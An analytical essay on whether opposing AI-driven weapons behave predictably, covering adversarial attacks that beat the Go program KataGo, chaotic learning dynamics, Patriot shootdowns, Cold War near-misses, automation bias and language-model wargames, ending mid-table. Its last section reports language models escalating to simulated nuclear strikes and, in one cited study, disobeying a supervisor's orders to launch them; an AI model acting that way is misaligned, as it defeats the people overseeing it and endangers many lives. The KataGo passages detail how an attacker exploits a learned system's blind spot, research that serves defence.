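Even an army that had the opponent's exact software would still have to predict how a learned system behaves in situations outside its training data. An image recogniser can only label the kinds of thing it was trained on, and Eckersley noted that such programs usually could not tell when they were looking at something strange. His best-known example was a toy turtle whose markings made recognition software classify it as a rifle. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2018, but the people of Zaporizhzhia who propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks hoped they could still confuse it.

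The most thorough experiments on this weakness used the board game Go. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed most of its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for the remaining weaknesses by training an adversarial policy, a strategy designed to make one particular opponent play badly.

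The attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it queried the copy for KataGo's replies. It had no access to the inner workings of KataGo's neural network, but it could run the network without limit. Its training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps before each move, a setting at which it plays well above the best humans. Searching longer helped KataGo only somewhat. At ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

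An adversarial program beats the Go program KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo then fails to defend. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring. A weapon with a flaw like this would give its supervisor no warning, because its confidence would stay high until it failed.

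#### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack then won none of 50 games against an updated version. But when Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against that version, the attacker started winning again with a slight variation of the same trick.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more systematically. The first continued the developers' own training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the network's design. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker beat each defended program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a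 summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Steps of search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

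Every defence was beaten, but the defences did make attacks harder. Attackers needed more computing for each win, and some attacks worked only against a defender that searched little. One attack won 81% of games against the nine-round program when it used 512 steps of search, but 4% when it used 4,096. In each of the nine rounds, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, but a new attacker would then usually find another variation. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually produce a Go program without such weaknesses.

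In the robot experiment, the attacker and defender also adapted to each other in turn. When the defending program limited how fast the robot's reported progress could change, a later attack changed its false reports slowly enough to stay just under the limit. In both experiments the result depended heavily on which side had adapted last, and two armies about to fight would not know which of them that was.

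Some of these findings apply to weapons better than others. The Go attacker could train indefinitely against a copy of its opponent, but most armies have no copy of an enemy's system. Without one, the attack was much weaker. Against two other strong programs it had not trained on, it won only 6.1% of games (Leela Zero) and 3.5% (ELF OpenGo). Capturing a drone with an unencrypted computer would remove much of that obstacle. People can also adapt an attack on one system for use against another. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help.

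In other ways, defending is easier in Go than in war. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. A battlefield weapon probably has more weaknesses than KataGo, though each is probably harder for an enemy to find.

### When both sides adapt

The Go attacker trained against an opponent whose program did not change. If both sides keep learning from each other, their behaviour may be chaotic. Chaotic behaviour follows fixed rules with no element of chance, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially until two situations that began nearly identical no longer resemble each other. This is another reason prediction can fail, even when an observer knows both programs exactly.

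Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found this in rock-paper-scissors. Two simulated players repeatedly adjust how often they choose each move, according to a standard learning rule:

rate of change of a move's frequency = current frequency × (the move's payoff − the player's average payoff)

Moves that do better than average against the opponent's current mix of moves become more common, and the others become rarer. The opponent's mix changes by the same rule, so which moves do well keeps changing too.

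In the ordinary game, where a tie is worth nothing, the frequencies of the players' moves cycled in regular patterns. When ties slightly favoured one player and equally disadvantaged the other, some starting points led to chaos, while others still led to regular patterns. The two kinds were so finely mixed that nobody could say in advance whether an arbitrary starting point would lead to chaos.

#### The prediction horizon

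The speed at which small differences grow is called the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. If a forecaster's initial error is δ, the error after *t* cycles is about δ × e^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ that matters. Solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

*t* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

With λ = 0.5 per cycle, the error grows by about 65% each cycle. An error of one millionth reaches 1 after about 28 cycles, or 55 seconds if a cycle lasts two seconds. Better measurement helps surprisingly little, because the error enters only through its logarithm. Sensors that are a thousand times more accurate add only about 14 cycles:

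| Initial error | Horizon if λ = 0.5 | Horizon if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 14 cycles | 138 cycles |
| One millionth | 28 cycles | 276 cycles |
| One billionth | 41 cycles | 414 cycles |

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured λ for a pair of weapons. Sato and colleagues calculated exponents no larger than about 0.05 to 0.06 per unit of time in their model, and that unit does not correspond to any number of combat cycles.

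Chaos is also different from runaway growth. An exchange with a constant loop gain above 1 grows exponentially, but it is easy to forecast if the gain is known. Starting with 1% more force means 1% more force in every later round. In a chaotic exchange, the forecast fails even if the level of force never rises.

#### How common is chaos?

Chaotic behaviour might be peculiar to rock-paper-scissors with altered ties, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players learning randomly generated games with 50 possible moves for each player. Each player kept a running score for every move and chose high-scoring moves more often. Some pairs settled on fixed strategies, some cycled, and some became chaotic. The chaotic games had long quiet periods with sudden bursts of change, rather like financial markets.

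Which of these happened depended largely on how directly the players' interests were opposed and how long they remembered past results. Learning tended to settle when the game was nearly zero-sum (one player's gain was close to the other's loss) and the players soon forgot old results. It tended towards chaos when their interests were less directly opposed and they had long memories. The most complicated behaviour appeared when interests were moderately opposed. Moderate opposition arguably describes war better than a zero-sum game does, since each side wants to win but both lose if the fighting spreads.

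Zero-sum games are not guaranteed to be stable, however. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that multiplicative weights, a widely used learning rule, is chaotic in these games. This is consistent with the random-game simulations, because Galla and Farmer found stability in zero-sum games only when memories were short, and the rule in the proof gives all past payoffs equal weight. The proof also holds when the two players use different rules from the same family, so opponents would not need matching software.

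The proof shows chaos in the scores that players keep for each move, but large differences in scores don't always produce large differences in play. A player who already chooses rock 99.9% of the time will play almost the same way if the score for rock doubles.

Choosing a different learning rule may not avoid the problem. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) examined a modified rule that gives extra weight to the latest result and is known to settle down in zero-sum games. They proved that it becomes chaotic in coordination games, where the players' interests coincide, while the original rule does the reverse. In a crisis the opponents' interests are partly opposed and partly shared, and the mixture can change as the crisis develops, so it's hard to say which rule would be safer.

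Slower learning helps more reliably. In the 2019 proof, when each learning step is half as large, small errors can take up to four times as long to double. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a related pattern in a model with large groups of learners, which settles at low learning rates and becomes unstable or chaotic at higher ones. In combat, however, the side that adapts faster usually has the advantage, so designers have an incentive to make their systems learn faster.

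More participants make the outcome harder to predict. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the random-game analysis beyond two players and found that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as players are added. If this applies to weapons at all, it applies most to large groups of drones that each learn separately. A group that shares the same software and memory may count as a single player.

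### Accidents that nobody designed

Even weapons that never learn can fail in ways their owners didn't expect. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are a normal result of operating technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he called them normal accidents. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

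His standard example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

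The same analysis includes a case with a real weapon. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft:

- On 24 March, a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly did not work properly, a weakness that training exercises had already revealed. The operator trusted the classification and approved the shot, which killed the crew.
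- After this, the army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready in order to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it went for that aircraft.

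Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a friendly American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, killing nobody. The pilot responded reasonably to what he could see, and the radar was presumably operating as programmed.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, but only a tiny fraction of its opportunities for such a mistake. With 60 batteries operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a target. If the chance of a fatal mistake is one in a million each time, the chance of at least one is 63% after a million occasions and 95% after three million. No realistic testing programme would find a fault that rare. A fault that shows up once in 100,000 interceptors would appear about every three months at the rate Ukraine's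 interceptors brought down drones in March 2026.

Two opposing automated forces would meet Perrow's conditions for accidents more fully than a power station does. Nobody has designed the combined system that forms when two armies' weapons fight, and each side is trying to make the other's half fail. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, everyone wanted the plant to work, and its designers had drawn up plans for all of it. Automation also makes the typical accident larger. People make mistakes in different ways, as Scharre points out, but a thousand weapons with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day.

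Perrow's theory is less useful for estimating how likely any of this is, because it gives no failure rate. It predicts that accidents will happen eventually, so a long period without one doesn't count against it. Nuclear power and space flight have also become safer since the 1970s, and the army corrected the faults behind the Patriot shootdowns. The theory is still a good reason to distrust anyone who promises that a complex weapon cannot fail.

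### How much is predictable after all

Of these findings, only the Patriot incidents concern a weapon, and in those both parties were on the same side. The others come from board games, a robot, mathematical models and civilian accidents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges that groups of interacting advanced AI systems are still rare, and that those in use often work in closely controlled places such as automated warehouses. The argument that two opposing weapons would be unpredictable is therefore mostly by analogy, and there are several reasons to think it overstates the problem.

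Averages can be predictable even when individual events are not. Sato and colleagues note that their chaotic players earn the same average payoff as players who follow the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing alone. In *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023), a model built from little data reproduced the overall pattern of a chaotic rock-paper-scissors game almost perfectly. Air defence seems to work partly like this. The share of Russia's jet-powered drones that got past Ukraine's defences in autumn 2026 was steady enough to plan ammunition orders, although nobody could have predicted which drones would get through.

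Averages are much less reassuring about escalation, because two nuclear powers might have only one clash between their automated forces, and the average outcome of a thousand clashes would not help them. A system can also have a good average and still pass through terrible states, such as a strike on a nuclear command post, that need to occur only once to cause escalation. Cheung and Piliouras proved that players using the multiplicative weights learning rule in a zero-sum game cannot stay indefinitely within any set of "good" mixed strategies, however good is defined, if the set excludes the extremes where a player almost never uses some move.

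A stronger objection is that today's weapons do not learn while they fight. Nothing investigators have published about the V2U or the Molniya suggests that its software changes in flight. Engineers change it between attacks, using what they learned from earlier ones. If this objection is right, the results on chaotic learning apply to the contest between the two sides' design teams, where a cycle takes weeks or months, rather than to the fight itself. At one cycle a month, a horizon of 28 cycles is more than two years.

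Fixed software can still be exploited. KataGo was fixed during the games it lost, and the same trick will keep working against a weapon that cannot learn until someone updates it. A fixed rule can also turn a tiny difference in input into a large difference in outcome. If a weapon attacks every ship that comes within five kilometres, a one-metre error in measuring the distance can decide whether it sinks a ship.

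The most dependable predictions are about limits. A drone cannot fly beyond its range, and a battery cannot fire more missiles than it has. Scharre describes the worst failure of an autonomous weapon as continuing to attack the wrong targets until its ammunition runs out. A commander can work out that worst case before launch from the number of weapons, the damage each can do and the area they can reach. The calculation doesn't depend on the enemy's software and isn't affected by chaos.

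A commander can set an upper limit on the damage their own weapons can do, for example by sending 20 drones with enough fuel for 30 kilometres instead of 500 with enough for 300. But they can only estimate the limit for the enemy's weapons, and neither limit accounts for what the two governments decide to do next.

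## What human hesitation does and what is lost without it

How two governments respond to a clash depends partly on whether anyone hesitates. Hesitation includes at least five things, though discussions of autonomous weapons often treat it as a single safeguard that automation removes. People fear what an attack will lead to, and they doubt what their instruments show. They sometimes refuse an order or argue until it changes. They can work out how a situation looks to the other side. They are also slow, which leaves time to discover mistakes.

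Software can copy some functions of human hesitation much more easily than others. The evidence about what hesitation does comes mostly from a few Cold War incidents whose details historians still dispute, and from surveys and experiments in which nobody was in danger.

### Fear of the consequences

The best evidence that fear restrains governments comes from nuclear strategy. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the threat of mutual destruction led the United States and the Soviet Union to rely less on pre-emptive strikes in their war plans. Nuclear powers also spent heavily on preventing accidents. Accidents raised tensions between countries many times, but according to the paper none led to escalation.

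This record cannot show how much of the restraint came from fear, and fear can also weaken it. The paper points out that a government has more reason to automate its nuclear forces if it worries that an enemy could destroy them in a first strike. The governments that most fear such a strike may therefore be the first to take people out of the process.

People also fear crossing particular thresholds. A firebreak is a threshold that decision-makers treat as different in kind and are reluctant to cross, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans see a firebreak between cyberattacks and physical attacks. As they explain in Good Authority, they recruited almost 1,100 US citizens on an online labour market, and each read about an attack on American infrastructure. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain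 Deterrence*, lists nine versions, all involving a power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. This let the researchers compare reactions to the same harm done in different ways.

When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory airstrikes was 42% after a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. People were less willing to support force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effect. Kreps and Schneider also published this finding in a 2019 journal article. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. Only about 120 people would have read each of the nine versions, so each percentage could be off by around nine points.

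The reason for the difference is unclear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, in which case the firebreak might disappear after the first one. They also mention that cyberattackers are harder to identify and that deaths from a failed power grid come days later. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on retaliation, notes that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism, which makes the difference harder to explain.

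The firebreak also weakens as the damage grows. In a survey described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted harsher retaliation for more harmful cyberattacks, especially those that killed. Billions of dollars in economic damage drew a similar response. The two surveys are compatible because people can favor milder retaliation for a cyberattack than for a missile strike and still demand force if the cyberattack is bad enough.

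People apply similar distinctions to their own side's weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes a study in which Allison, Herzog and Sukin asked Americans to judge hypothetical military strikes. The type of weapon affected their answers even when casualties and effectiveness were the same.

Surveys of the public are weak evidence about leaders, although Kreps and Schneider say that American decision-makers in crisis wargames were more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to answer them with military force. An automated weapon system that scales its response to the damage suffered would treat a thousand deaths from malware the same as a thousand deaths from missiles, unless someone added a firebreak between the two.

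### Doubt about the data: Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite indicated that the United States had launched five ballistic missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker outside Moscow that monitored the satellites. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. Instead, he correctly reported to his superiors that the alarm was false.

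*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) and other popular accounts suggest that Petrov may have saved the world. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear weapons, accepts Petrov's account of the night but doubts that he averted a war. On his project's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he explains that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, rather than launch missiles on a warning alone. Even the faster option it was developing in the 1980s required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before a launch.

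Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself either, because the computer automatically sent it up the chain of command. At least three levels above the satellite operators would have assessed it, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. If none had, the most drastic step available was a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate without launching anything.

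Podvig makes a strong case about what the procedures were but a weaker one about what frightened officials would have done. He concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

Petrov's call still added a judgement about what an attacker would want, which no sensor could have supplied. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites' designers were proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the signals, but that night the computer got them wrong. If Podvig is right, though, the bigger safeguard was the policy of waiting for explosions, which did not depend on one officer's state of mind.

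### Refusal, understanding and slowness: submarine B-59

The best-known example of a person stopping an attack that a commander had ordered comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The incident may also show the value of understanding an opponent and of acting slowly.

On the night of 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced to charge its batteries while American ships and aircraft pursued it. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, depth charges and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, where the lights blinded him.

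The National Security Archive (2022) relays an account of what happened next from Ryurik Ketov, another submarine commander. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

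Ketov was not there, however, and the witnesses disagree:

| Witness | Where he was | His account |
|---|---|---|
| Vasili Arkhipov | On the tower with Savitsky | The captain could have dived by instinct and assumed it was war, but within a couple of minutes it became clear that the plane was firing past them. Arkhipov mentioned neither a nuclear order nor his own role |
| Vadim Orlov | On board, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready while the submarine was still submerged, and Arkhipov helped to change his mind |
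| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov | On board, but not on the tower | Savitsky gave the order while submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced |
| Ryurik Ketov | Commanding another submarine, B-4 | Savitsky gave the order on the tower, after surfacing |

The timing in the second and third rows comes from Peace News, which thinks Arkhipov probably did play an important part. In the popular version, three senior officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this version but warns that the details are controversial.

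If Ketov is right, nobody refused an order, because Arkhipov talked Savitsky out of his order before it reached anyone who could have refused it. Accounts describe Arkhipov as Savitsky's equal or superior, which gave him the standing to do this. A junior officer might have kept quiet. Arkhipov also seems to have needed to understand the Americans more than to sympathize with them. His own account describes the shock their actions caused, but he could tell what they were trying to do.

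The blocked stairway matters only in Ketov's version, but in every version Savitsky had time to change his mind before anything irreversible happened. An exchange with two-second cycles would go through about 60 cycles in the couple of minutes that Arkhipov mentions.

### When people make things worse

People do not reliably slow a crisis down. Savitsky panicked in the same incident in which Arkhipov stayed calm, and in some of the worst incidents people made the error even though the machine was correct.

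In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a crew under extreme stress. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship the year before.

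The 2024 paper says the crew did not seem to take in what Aegis was showing, while *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the crew rejected it. Misreading a display and distrusting it call for different remedies, but in either case an automatic system acting on its own identification would have had no reason to fire.

Self-preservation can have the same effect as stress. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American investigation reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). (Official accounts date this to the night of 22–23 March, slightly earlier than Scharre's book does.) The crew believed a radar-homing missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified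 the jet as its flight path changed, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary.

The crew could not have known that waiting was safe, because if the object had been a missile, it might have killed them. A battery with no people near it could have waited and risked only equipment. The same applies to the American F-16 pilot who destroyed a friendly Patriot radar after it locked on to him. A drone in his place could have held fire and risked only the aircraft. Holding fire with an uncrewed weapon also carries less political risk, because governments tend to react more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew.

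This is a good argument for automation, but it depends on how the owner programs the weapons. An army that fears losing 500 drones on the ground may program them to fire first. Many automatic defences also protect people, such as a warship's crew, so waiting still puts lives at risk. An opponent can also be less patient with an aircraft that has no pilot, as Japan's harsher rule for drones showed in 2013. No published experiment has tested whether armies give their uncrewed weapons more cautious rules.

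Automation can also leave people more time to hesitate. If leaders have ten minutes to respond to a warning and their staff need six to process it, software that processes it in one minute gives the leaders nine minutes to decide instead of four. Horowitz and colleagues expect this benefit in nuclear operations when designers use automation well.

Counting incidents cannot show whether people calm crises more often than they inflame them. An attack that somebody talked a commander out of may leave no evidence, whereas a shootdown leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. But popular history may give individuals too much credit, because people who prevent disasters make better stories than people who follow a sound procedure.

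### Why a supervisor may not slow anything down

A person who supervises while the machine does the work may add very little restraint, even though this compromise keeps a human in or on the loop.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In the Tornado case, a person approved the shot. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the army had made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode and trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that this approach would suit heavy missile attacks but suited the 2003 war in Iraq poorly.

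The panel's figures show how badly it fitted. Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles amid the 41,000 coalition sorties. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. Even at one flight in 10,000, nearly a third of the alarms would have been false. These error rates are illustrative, but they show that an operator could have had good reason to doubt an alarm even if the system rarely mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

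The US Navy's Aegis system has very similar automatic modes, but the Navy gives people a larger role. Several sailors help identify each aircraft. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might fail, and told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. A person who follows that rule under pressure brings about as much doubt to the decision as a program would.

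#### The West Point experiment

Evidence on how soldiers respond to AI advice is still scarce. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point took part in an experiment by Kahn and colleagues. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

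The comparison group consisted of 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from the 9,000 adults whom Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had surveyed in nine countries. The figures below cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice:

| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
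| Same, when the AI was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch although the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may be part of the reason. The cadets also knew more about AI. This could matter because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to trust it too much.

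The third row probably overstates how much good advice both groups ignored, though Kahn and colleagues interpret it as showing that the groups ignored a great deal. The count for the cadets, 516 rounds, is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a correct first answer and there was nothing to switch.

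The experiment is encouraging about trained people who have a few seconds and a clear picture, but less informative about weapons supervisors. The cadets faced no danger and earned a small amount of course credit. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. An army would presumably describe any weapon it fields as well tested. The experiment also tested only how people respond to advice, whereas a supervisor on the loop can fail by not intervening when the machine acts on a mistake without asking first.

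#### Better machines and less time

Making a weapon system more accurate may make its human supervisor less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has watched a system make a thousand correct identifications has little reason to check the next one.

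Supervisors are also getting less time. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military reportedly used its Maven software to give commanders the information they needed for decisions within minutes rather than hours or days. Earlier, an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller team may make fewer mistakes, but it also has far fewer people who could notice one.

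Much of the judging may be over before the supervisor sees a target. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of judgement into the system. A supervisor who sees only a label and a confidence score has no independent basis for doubting them.

### What software could copy

Slowness is the easiest of the five to write into software. A program could require an uncrewed battery to keep checking a target until the last moment it could still intercept it. Such a rule would probably have saved the Tornado. The military drawback is that a weapon that waits may lose to a faster one.

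Engineers can also build some kinds of doubt into software. They can require two independent sensors to agree before the software acts on an alarm, and they can make it account for how rare real attacks are. They could even add Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles, now that it is widely known. Building in doubt about something nobody anticipated is harder. The Go program KataGo still estimated a high chance of winning in games it was about to lose, and nobody has found a dependable way to make a learned system detect all its own mistakes.

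Designers can program firebreaks as fixed prohibitions, such as never attacking command posts or never crossing a border, as long as the weapon can recognise a command post and determine its own position. Fear of the consequences is harder to program. A designer can make software penalise escalation, but somebody has to estimate how large the penalty should be in situations that have never occurred. Fear also restrains an opponent partly because each side knows that the other side's leaders could die too. An opponent cannot see a penalty written into secret code and has little reason to trust it.

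The most important kind of human refusal is turning down an order that the rules allow because it has stopped making sense. Nobody knows how to build a weapon that does this dependably while still obeying the orders its commanders need it to obey. Software can reject an order that breaks a rule, and designers can require two programs to approve an attack, though identical copies are likely to make the same mistake.

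A person may hold back because they understand what an opponent is trying to do. Two militaries could agree on signals of restraint in advance and program their weapons to recognise them. Language models can also reason about what an opponent wants, but in the political scientist Kenneth Payne's simulated crises they often escalated even when they did. No published account describes a weapon in service that can recognise an unfamiliar action as an attempt to avoid a fight.

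## How AI models behave when they face each other in simulated crises

Researchers can study an exchange that involves no human decisions by having AI systems play both sides of an invented international crisis. These systems are large language models, which are trained on text and can reason in words and choose actions. They play national leaders or their advisers, so the experiments do not test the software that steers weapons. The program that picks out propane tanks for a Molniya drone, for example, does not assess whether an opponent is bluffing.

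The results matter more for military planning, where language models are starting to appear. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models to draft operation plans and orders. The US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific are due to get it first, under human oversight.

### The early experiments

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created a wargame that later researchers have reused. Copies of the same language model played eight invented nations, which responded to each other over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences.

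*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarizes a study in which all five models tested escalated early on and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that most of the models occasionally made a sudden violent or nuclear move. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, the only one that developers had not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

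These models are very old, but newer ones have not always done better. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 more recent models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Neither experiment shows whether people would have done any better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people across four crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The models mostly justified their choices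 in terms of stability and reducing risk.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Payne (2026) ran a much more detailed experiment in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

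On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal announced what the model would do, but the action could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each one a score, but the models saw only the descriptions:

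| Type of action | Number of options | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture | 8 | −95 to −5 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals and threats, up to one limited strike | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Larger nuclear strikes and ultimatums | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 |

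The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two scores was larger. A side won outright if it took a five-point lead. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won.

Payne also added accidents. Any action scored at 125 or more had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one, and the opponent saw just the more extreme action.

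### How far the models went

The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels. Each model has 14 results because both sides count when it plays itself. GPT-5.2's 14% in the last row therefore represents two games.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
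| Threat against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

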